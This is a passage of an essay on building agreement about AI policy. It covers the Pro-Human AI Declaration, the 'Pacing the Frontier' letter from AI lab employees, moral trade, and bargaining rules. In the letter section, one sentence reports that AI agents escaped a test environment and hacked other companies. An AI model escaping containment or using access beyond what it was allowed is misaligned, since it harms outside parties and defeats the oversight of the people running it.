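It would be hard to trace any law to the joint text. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that even policies both sides find easy would be a huge challenge in practice, and that if people can't achieve those, there is little hope for more radical ones. The text may still be useful in arguments. One reader thanked its authors for "removing ammunition" from people who treat expert disagreement as a reason to abandon all caution.

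### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, held a secret meeting on AI at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. About 90 people came, and none of them knew who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for The Verge, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. Progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president met commentators who support Donald Trump.

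The organisers had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan and held workshops to write the text. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't come to New Orleans but helped draft it. The group ratified the text there, and the Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March.

It has 33 principles under five themes, with seven, six, seven, six and seven principles respectively. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the Institute's press release, also gives 33. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34, which appears to be a miscount. The themes, with an example of each, are:

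- keeping humans in charge (powerful systems must have an off-switch)
- avoiding concentration of power (no government bailouts for AI companies)
- protecting the human experience (companies must test chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release)
- human agency and liberty (no legal personhood for AI)
- responsibility and accountability for AI companies (criminal penalties for executives in certain cases)

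The declaration's signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed. The organisations that signed include the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The declaration's website later listed more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations.

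Nguyen reports that 94% of the people at the meeting approved even the least popular principle. This is remarkable for such a group, but it isn't quite an overlap, because about five of the roughly 90 people there did not approve that principle, and the figure doesn't show how many accepted all 33. Signing also commits people to less than it seems. In the version dated New Orleans, the Future of Life Institute has signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. Only the Institute's name appears under the preamble, which attacks a "race to replace" humans.

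Some signatories added reservations. The Project Liberty Institute strongly supported the general vision, but wrote that the parts on legal liability and on keeping AI markets competitive "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. In its own statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, supported the spirit of the declaration and added what it thought was missing, including collective bargaining, copyright and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. These are large additions, and some of the conservatives and business people on the list might well have refused them.

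Some of the principles are much more concrete than others. An official could check whether a company labels AI-generated content or has tested its chatbot, but nobody could check whether AI development prioritises "creating authentic value". The superintelligence principle falls in between. It would prohibit development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but it does not specify who decides when scientists agree.

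That principle closely follows an open letter that the Institute launched in October 2025, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety. Bannon, Beck and Rice had all signed it. The meeting's agenda page already contained draft principles and a draft preamble by the Future of Life Institute. This doesn't make the agreement false, but the organisers had chosen guests and wording that made it likely.

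The declaration omits at least one point on which the participants apparently agreed. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that they quickly agreed AI alone should not run autonomous lethal weapons. The declaration rules out AI control only of weapons of mass destruction, which would not cover an armed drone.

The Future of Life Institute then polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles (*New Poll*, 2026). Most respondents (80%) preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast development with light rules. The first approach had the support of 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. Sixty-nine percent of respondents favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, and 9% opposed it.

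The poll is good evidence that these ideas aren't partisan. It is weaker evidence that voters would accept the policies, because the Institute chose the wording and the summaries it tested mention hardly any downsides. The first approach was also presented along with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, which few people would reject.

Around the time of the declaration, the Institute was running an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, although as a charity it can't support candidates. Five days after publication, it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counsellors. Work on that partnership had probably started before the declaration came out.

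Some signatories have since backed a proposal far more concrete than most of the declaration. In May 2026, Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser joined over 60 of Trump's allies in asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the proposal came from one side of the coalition, and the prevailing view in the White House was that America needs light regulation to win the AI race.

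Weingarten hopes that lawmakers who can ignore a teachers' union will be nervous when churches, other unions and people from the other party make the same demand. So far the coalition has shown that it can sign a statement and run a campaign. A better test would be a bill that needs both Weingarten's and Bannon's supporters to call their representatives.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later, employees of OpenAI and its competitors published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support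 an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

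On the first day, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. So most employees didn't sign, although many may never have considered it. Mowshowitz points out that the share was much higher among the best-known people.

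These employees want quite different things, as The Decoder observed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll mentioned an indefinite ban as something people might urgently want. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

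Mowshowitz attributes this breadth to three choices in the wording. The statement separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one. It uses the word "pace" instead of "pause". It also doesn't spell out how bad things could get, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of the danger.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objects to the last of these. He thinks the public will take "emerging risks" to mean more hacking incidents, while many signatories mean that AI might wipe out humanity. He also complains that anyone who reads about "security measures" will think ordinary precautions could contain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate, and defends it because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

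Both have a point. Gao and Ball can want the same tools without sharing a fear, so vagueness about their reasons does little harm to their agreement, but it may mislead outsiders about how worried the signatories are. The request is also vague. "Technical and governance tools" could mean hardware that detects secret training runs, a treaty, or a committee that meets twice a year, and a government could set up the committee and claim to have done what they asked.

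Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Employees of Google and Meta signed, but Mowshowitz named neither company among the endorsers and found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing at that point. Opponents called the idea international tyranny or a way for the companies to protect their profits.

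An endorsement is easy to give when somebody else has to do the work. Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone, and this gives them a reason to ask for a government's help. But the companies could start designing the tools themselves, as John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged when he signed. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said that antitrust law may be an obstacle for competitors who coordinate a slowdown.

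The employees had asked the government to help the companies coordinate. In a September 2026 reply, the lawmakers who wrote three state laws on AI safety asked the companies to go ahead and work together. Their statement describes coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier" as likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan updated her FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, to cover catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. By December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei had set out what he thought AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic was already taking. OpenAI had agreed to let some form of outside evaluators work inside the company. It had also published figures on how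 well its models predict text and suggested that companies use this measure to track the pace of progress.

Some of these steps are concrete, and a shared measure of progress is the kind of tool the employees asked for. It is unclear how much credit the letter deserves, because the hacking incident a week before it and the alarming report about Anthropic's research a few months after could each have moved politicians and companies without it. The letter probably did make it easier for people in the industry to say publicly that a slowdown might be necessary. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic about the future when the letter came out.

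### Who is left out

Leaving people out is the easiest way to enlarge an overlap. In the hypothetical group of four, audits became acceptable to everyone once Dev left. The organisers of the New Orleans meeting similarly invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate earlier events through their size and money.

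The Institute's own history partly supports her view. In 2017 it published 23 principles for AI research, the Asilomar AI Principles, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute, says that former colleagues now head large corporations that are trying to build AGI before their rivals. Including the industry didn't prevent this race. Still, companies will hardly feel bound by principles they had no part in, so the declaration depends even more on governments to enforce it.

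Without the companies, the group could also agree on things that executives would resist, such as criminal penalties for executives. Many people in the industry could probably accept other parts of the declaration, such as off-switches and labels, and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman has since signed all of it. The coalition and the company employees also share at least one fear. The declaration rejects AI that can "autonomously self-improve", and the employees worry about AI that automates AI research. The coalition wants to forbid this and the employees want to be able to slow it down, so they might agree on independent review of such systems before anyone builds them.

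Ben, who fears vast suffering, has a different reason to feel left out. Under the declaration, nobody may grant AI systems legal personhood, and nobody should design systems that deserve it. Ben would gladly accept the rule about design, since he doesn't want anyone to create digital minds that can suffer. But if somebody creates them anyway, the rule against personhood denies them a legal protection they may need. Allen recalled that the participants quickly agreed to oppose AI personhood, which suggests that few of them thought like Ben.

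Even the second part can divide people. In late 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a paper calling for developers to "neutralise" AI systems, so that nobody could claim the systems deserve rights. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, reports many negative reactions to the paper and agrees with them. He would prefer that companies not build such systems at all, and thinks engineering the relevant traits away would make AI less capable and less safe.

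The company employees left out most of the people their request affects. They addressed only the US government, although they wanted an international effort. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start, but no Chinese company is among the leading signatories. Supporters of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, published their own letter in the same weeks. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Tools for controlling how fast a few large companies develop AI may not work on models that thousands of people have already copied.

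Whether a missing signatory matters depends on what the group wants to do. A campaign about chatbots and children can succeed without the AI companies' consent if enough voters and legislators support it, but an international slowdown needs both the companies and China.

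## When the overlap is too small: compromise and trade

A group with a small overlap can often find more to do together by combining proposals. In the four-person example, Dev refused outside audits and Ben refused faster medical AI, so neither proposal was in the overlap. Suppose the four people rate each proposal on a scale where 0 means having no agreement.

| | Outside audits | Faster medical AI | Both together |
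|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Chloe | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Dev | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Dev loses 1 from the audits but gains 3 from the medical AI. Ben loses 1 from the medical AI and gains 3 from the audits. All four prefer the package to nothing, though the group would not accept either half alone.

Nobody had to change their mind, because the group only had to consider packages as well as single proposals. Six proposals make 2⁶ = 64 packages, counting the empty one, and everyone may accept a package even if some of them dislike part of it. Negotiating issues separately makes an overlap easier to reach on each issue, but the group can miss such packages. If the four decide on audits on Monday and medical AI on Tuesday, they will reject both.

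Adding the two ratings works only if neither policy changes how someone values the other. Dev dislikes audits because they delay releases, and if they also delayed the medical AI, he might rate the package at −0.5 instead of 2. The four would then need a deadline for the auditors. The trade also works only if the objections are mild enough. If Ben had rated faster medical AI at −4, the audits would not have made up for it.

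### Moral trade

The deal between Ben and Dev is an example of moral trade, in which people with different moral views each do something for the other's cause. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term more broadly, as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, so it also covers a vegetarian who pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time. Paul gives up a slight convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

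Moral trade is possible even when two people want opposite things. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

The two donors don't have to agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each believes that their own side spends money twice as well as the other, each would think that the two opposed donations amount to a net $500 for their own side. Giving the combined $2,000 to Oxfam is still better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign, because 2,000 × 1/4 = 500. A donor to a campaign for halting superintelligence could make the same bargain with a donor to a campaign for faster AI development, if they can find a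 third cause they both like.

When neither side likes the other's project enough to join it, Ord suggests a lottery. Suppose Ana and Ben each get a value of 5 from working alone. If they work together on Ana's project, she gets 12 and he gets 4, and on Ben's project it is the other way round. Neither joint project is acceptable to both. But if they toss a coin, each can expect (12 + 4)/2 = 8. Any lottery that gives each project at least a 1/8 chance is at least as good for both as working alone. They could also pick one project, and the person who gets their way could move some of their donations to the other's favourite charity. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns.

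A trade between two people can make things worse by everyone else's standards. Ord thinks these harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, since many trades will also please outsiders. This argument is reasonable for a large market in moral trades, but it is less reassuring when a small coalition bargains over AI policy and most of the people affected have nothing to offer.

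### Trust, and what would have happened anyway

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, and he separates two problems. The first is whether the other person does what they promised. Somebody buying fruit can inspect it, but Victoria isn't there to see what Paul eats for lunch. They could check on each other now and then, show receipts for donations, or deposit money that a cheat would lose. Regular checks also give both a reason to keep their promises, because being caught cheating would end a deal they want to continue.

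People's moral theories also affect whether they will keep a deal. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism (judging acts only by their results) imply that a person should break a deal once the other side has delivered, if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. Someone who believes that breaking promises is wrong in itself makes a better trading partner. Rawls had a similar doubt about utilitarians as members of an overlapping consensus.

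The second problem is harder. Paul needs to know that Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway, and she needs to know that he wasn't about to give up meat. Neither may be sure even about themselves. Suppose giving up meat costs Paul 3 and her donation is worth 10 to him. If there is a probability q that she would have donated regardless, the deal benefits him only if

10 × (1 − q) > 3,

which means that q must be below 0.7. An AI company might likewise offer to accept audits in return for political support when it had already decided to hire auditors. A contract can't help, because no court can observe what would have happened without the deal. Ord's advice is to keep deals short, perhaps a year, and to make them with friends or people of known character. This favours coalitions whose members have worked together for some time.

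Trade can also reward bad behaviour. A man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping somebody will pay him to stop, and Dev might exaggerate his opposition to audits to get more for dropping it. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they did more harm than good. That would limit the damage but also end the honest trades.

### Would people do it?

People have already tried a few moral trades. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes. An Al Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader, and in return a Nader supporter in a closely contested state would vote for Gore. Gore would get a vote where it might matter, and Nader would still get one towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later held that honest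 vote swapping without payment was protected speech.

Before the 2012 election, a law professor built Repledge, a site that would have paired donors to the two parties and sent their matched donations to charity instead. It closed before anyone could trade. Ord blames unresolved legal questions, because the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 when asked for advice. Pelc says in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that the commission eventually approved the site and that the project ran out of money.

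Pelc, a political scientist, also counts debt-for-nature swaps as moral trade. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

Pelc ran two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans in 2024 to find out how ordinary people feel about moral trade. In the first, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met Taylor, who wanted to give $100 to the opposite cause. A friend suggested that both give the money to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital. 86.2% accepted when the money would have gone to the Democrats and Republicans, and 73% accepted when it would have gone to pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

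Pelc then tried to make the trade less attractive in a second survey, held in the last days before the presidential election. All 2,139 participants were Democrats or Republicans, and the alternative was public park conservation, which he expected few people to feel strongly about. Around 83% still accepted the trade. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78% against 88%), but whether the opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan made hardly any difference.

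These figures probably overstate how many people would actually trade, because the money was imaginary and accepting cost nothing. The paper is also an early draft. Its results on people's reservations are more useful. In the first survey, the most common specific worry was that Taylor wouldn't keep the deal. For party donations, 305 of 1,122 people chose this, while only 44 said they would be betraying their beliefs. For abortion, 256 said they distrusted Taylor and 140 said they would be betraying their beliefs.

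Contrary to Pelc's expectation, people liked moral trade less if they first read that members of Congress often trade votes to pass each other's bills. So anyone proposing a trade between AI camps should probably not compare it to a deal in Congress.

He also warns that polarisation leaves less to trade. Victoria can trade with Paul because he doesn't mind giving up meat. If diet, poverty and every other issue became a test of loyalty to one of two parties, neither of them would have anything they didn't mind giving up. AI policy isn't yet a simple contest between two parties, as the mixed list of signatories to the Pro-Human AI Declaration shows, so there may still be time to make such deals.

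### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people object to moral trade in principle. A campaigner for abortion rights may want others to support those rights on moral grounds, and find bought support worthless or even insulting. In Pelc's surveys, about 14% of those asked about party donations and 17% of those asked about abortion said mainly that people shouldn't make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs. The text about Congress put off people who judge acts by duties and principles, but not those who judge them by results.

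Ord replies, first, that many trades don't require anyone to do something they think is wrong. Victoria doesn't have to eat meat, and giving to the poor doesn't violate her principles. Second, we often give people selfish reasons to behave well, for instance by threatening murderers with prison, and few of us value the lives this saves any less. A moral theory would be strange if it didn't rank a world where poor people get help as better, whatever the donor's motive.

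Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money for it, but more willing when offered something else they hold sacred. By this reasoning, Dev would do better to offer Ben protection for digital minds than a donation to spend as he likes.

These replies show that people with strict principles can still make many trades, but there are some they will always refuse. Someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives won't agree to let a company train a dangerous AI system, whatever they are offered in return. The rest of the group can still trade with this person on other matters, and at least learns which refusals are final.

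### Compromise instead of a fight

In the cases so far, each side could carry on alone if they didn't reach an agreement. Tomasik considers a harsher situation, in which two sides race to build the first artificial general intelligence and the winner gains complete control of the future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering of wild animals, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear.

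Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If both have a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, keeping some of every species and starting with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this agreement at 60, so both prefer it to the race.

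Both sides gain because their priorities differ. The ecologists mainly want variety and majestic animals, and the welfarists mainly want less suffering, so each side can concede what matters least to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, add that people whose views look similar may have less to trade. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, they can't build a temple that satisfies both. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. People who need little are the easiest to trade with. Those who want an ordinary good life for humanity could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want.

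But one side may still prefer to fight if it values having everything far more than twice as much as having half. Most people don't, because they value the first things they get more than the later ones. Tomasik imagines someone who wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks its value grows with the square of the matter in it. If M is all the matter available, fighting for a 50% chance of everything is worth M²/2, while a compromise that guarantees half the matter is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4, so this person would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

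A side that expects to grow may also want to wait before making a deal. Tomasik believes concern for wild animals will spread, so he wouldn't accept a poor deal on their behalf now. He compares this to a startup refusing a buyout, and admits that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

Overconfidence may be the most common reason the two sides fail to reach a deal. Tomasik sometimes describes the possible deals with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − W²/100 if the welfarists get W. The best equal deal on this curve gives each side about 62. If both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70, and no deal on the curve gives both that much. They can't both be right, but neither will know who is wrong until the race is over. Such overconfidence could easily arise in the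 competition to build advanced AI, where companies and governments keep their progress secret.

Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness. A side with a 1% chance of winning can't expect much, and farm animals or digital minds, who have no chance, get nothing unless somebody with power speaks for them. He has serious doubts about settling space, but he is willing to let others do it and hopes that they will keep safeguards against suffering in return. Ben, who shares those doubts, could offer Ana roughly the same deal.

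### Choosing among acceptable deals

When several deals are acceptable to everyone, the group needs some way to pick one. A simple rule is to choose the deal x with the largest sum of ratings,

u₁(x) + u₂(x) + ... + uₙ(x).

Another, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains over the fallback,

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × ... × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

If any member gains nothing, the product of the members' gains is zero, so a deal that leaves someone at their fallback can't win if another deal benefits everyone.

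In Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists have a 20% chance, so their fallbacks are 80 and 20. Here are three deals on his curve.

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 94.2 | 118.2 | 4 × 14.2 ≈ 57 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 122.4 | 14 × 8.4 ≈ 118 |
| 44 | 80.6 | 124.6 | 24 × 0.6 ≈ 15 |

The third deal has the largest sum, but the ecologists get almost nothing and might not sign. The second has the largest product. It gives the weaker side a gain of 14 and the stronger side 8.4, so both have a clear reason to keep to the agreement.

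Another weakness of the sum rule is that it requires the group to compare one person's ratings with another's. If Dev multiplied all his ratings by ten, he would get his way much more often. Under the product rule this would make no difference, because every deal's product would be ten times as large.

In the earlier chatbot example, both sides could accept sending between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict version. The hospital wanted 62.5% and the safety team wanted 70%. To use the sum rule, somebody has to decide how bad a refusal is compared with a harmful reply. The rule gives 70% if one percentage point of harmful replies counts for more than 12.5 points of refusals, and 62.5% if it counts for less. If each side's gain rises steadily from its own limit, the product rule gives the midpoint, 66.25%, however refusals are weighed against harmful replies.

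In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule better matches people's judgments. They told participants that a local health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and asked which was the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would make medical visits $101 cheaper for two of the groups and $1 cheaper for the third. Another would make visits $51 cheaper for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

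In scenarios where the two rules led to different options, people clearly favoured the product. Without charts, they chose the product's option in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With charts, they chose the product's option in between 145 and 165 of 216 answers and the sum's in between 24 and 38. They preferred the product's option both with charts that made it look biggest and with charts that made the sum's option look biggest. The results with charts are more reliable, because without them people often missed the best option even when both rules led to the same one.

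This is good evidence about what people call a compromise, but the word suggests that everybody should get something. If Moore and colleagues had asked which proposal was fairest, or which would do the most good, people might have answered differently. All the participants lived in the United States, and they judged as outsiders with nothing to lose. Every group also had the same fallback, so the study doesn't show whether people would think the ecologists should get more if they were more likely to win.

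The choice of rule often makes no difference. When Moore and colleagues generated outcomes at random between 1 and 101, the rules gave different results in about 17% of cases. In three existing collections of moral judgments and dilemmas, they gave different results in 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases.

### When everyone wants something and nobody pays

People who all want the same thing may still not get it, because each of them benefits once it exists, even if they paid nothing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains how this applies to *moral public goods*, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty, an end to factory farming, or a lower risk of extinction.

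In a simple example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only the owner values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person rates a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1. If they all act alone, everyone makes simulations and gets 1,000. If they all choose happy civilisations, each person gets 1 from every galaxy, or 1,000,000, which is a thousand times more.

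But if one of them breaks the agreement while the rest keep it, that person gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, or 1,000,999 in total, which is slightly better still. An agreement that everyone keeps is in the overlap, but each of them would rather be the only one to break it. If they all break it, they are back at 1,000.

This affects people who worry about AI as well. Ana, Ben and Chloe may all want more research on AI that fails safely, yet each may put their own money into a cause the others don't share. Leibo and colleagues made a similar point about efforts to prevent extinction. A group that shares goals still has to settle who pays how much and what happens to those who don't pay.

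Forethought considers three ways to get people to contribute to a shared good. Governments can tax people and pay for what most of them want, which works on a large scale but makes some people pay for things they don't value. Communities can use social norms to shame people into contributing, though this probably works only in groups of hundreds or thousands. People can also sign voluntary contracts, but free riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, someone might even alter their own mind to stop wanting the good, so that they had no reason to pay. A coalition can't tax anyone, but most coalitions are small enough for norms to work, and a funder can promise to pay only if the others do.

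The larger the group, the more everyone gains from each person's contribution. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping some authority that can collect contributions. It also expects these trades to yield far more than exchanges like Victoria and Paul's. Two people who each own a galaxy and make it nearly perfect by both their standards can at best double what each of them gets. A hundredfold gain this way would require something that nearly a hundred different moral views all considered close to ideal.

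The case for large gains depends on people giving more when their money does more good. If they always give the same share of their income to good causes, coordination won't raise the total. Many people behave like this today, and rarely give a larger share when they learn that some charities are very effective. People may also prefer to work with a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as one that everybody wants. If there are a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion people, pooling money with them is worth ten times as much to this person as pooling it with everyone. People who share most of Ana's values may likewise prefer to fund their own projects together than to join a broad coalition that pays only for what everyone wants.

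### Threats

The most worrying way to get a deal is to threaten someone. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he agrees, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer, so either way he is worse off than if Alice had never existed.

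A threat deliberately worsens someone's fallback so that more options become acceptable to them. When Alice threatens Bob, her demand lies in the overlap because both of them prefer it to what she will do otherwise. The definition doesn't distinguish this from an honest trade. To tell the two apart, one can ask what each person would have had if the other had left them alone. Victoria and Paul are both better off by that standard, but Bob isn't.

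Even if people carry out very few threats, the harm could be enormous. Suppose a share f of all resources goes into carrying them out, and the rest creates good things worth 1 per unit. If each unit spent on a threat creates something that counts as −w, the future is worth

(1 − f) − w × f.

For Ana, who gives suffering a weight of 1, the result stays positive until half of all resources go into threats, while for Ben, who gives it a weight of 1,000, it turns negative at about 0.1%. Ben therefore has mixed interests in a world where everyone bargains, because he could trade for the protection of minds that suffer, but he would also be the easiest person to blackmail.

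MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot. That seems right on most views, since few people would gain from a world full of blackmail. But they aren't sure that everybody would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped blackmail, or that such a system would last. They also say that researchers publish little on the subject, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

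Better technology for making agreements could help both honest traders and blackmailers. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI will make unbreakable contracts possible, which would solve much of the trust problem Ord describes. But people who can bind themselves to keep a promise may also be able to bind themselves to carry out a threat. Courts already refuse to enforce contracts to commit crimes, and designers could build the same refusal into new systems. People would then have to agree on which acts to forbid, and Alice, who sees nothing wrong with mistreating animals, would have reason to oppose forbidding it.

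## Why an overlap can disappear in extreme futures

Ana and Ben want opposite things for the galaxy but can both support incident reporting today, perhaps partly because neither can affect the galaxy yet. Scott Alexander argues in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that moral views with similar implications in ordinary cases have very different implications once people can do almost anything.

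### Why moral views agree about ordinary cases

Alexander starts from a statistical point made by a commenter on the forum LessWrong. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

Happiness works similarly. Everybody agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But two people who learned the word "happy" from such cases may have learned slightly different concepts, and they might only notice when someone asks whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

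Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Nearly every moral view condemns stealing from the poor and approves of giving to charity, partly because people only find a view plausible if it fits such cases. With unlimited power, though, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer might have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares theories of wellbeing to curves that pass through the same few points but are far apart everywhere else.

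Alexander doubts that his metaphor is strong enough. The person with the best grip still has good arms, but a religious believer would see a universe of blissful nerve tissue as an abomination, not as second best. He prefers the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Even one person can have this problem if they have always thought of morality as following both lines at once.

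The difference between the two pictures matters for cooperation because people whose views differ only in the way grip and arm strength do will still like each other's favourite futures. If their views diverge like the train lines, one person's favourite future may be terrible to another.

### Two people and a million options

Suppose Ana and Dev each score every option. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If Ana gives an option a score of x, Dev's score for it is 0.8x on average.

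Now let Ana choose her favourite from n options. If the best of n options has an expected score of m, Dev can expect 0.8m from Ana's choice, whereas his own favourite would give him m. His shortfall is

m − 0.8m = 0.2m.

| Number of options | Dev's own favourite | Ana's favourite, as Dev scores it | Shortfall | Options Dev would score higher than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 | about 1 |
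| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 | about 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 | about 50 |

The chance that Ana and Dev have the same favourite is about 80% with two options and falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Among a million options, Ana scores many almost as high as her favourite, and Dev will probably like one of those better.

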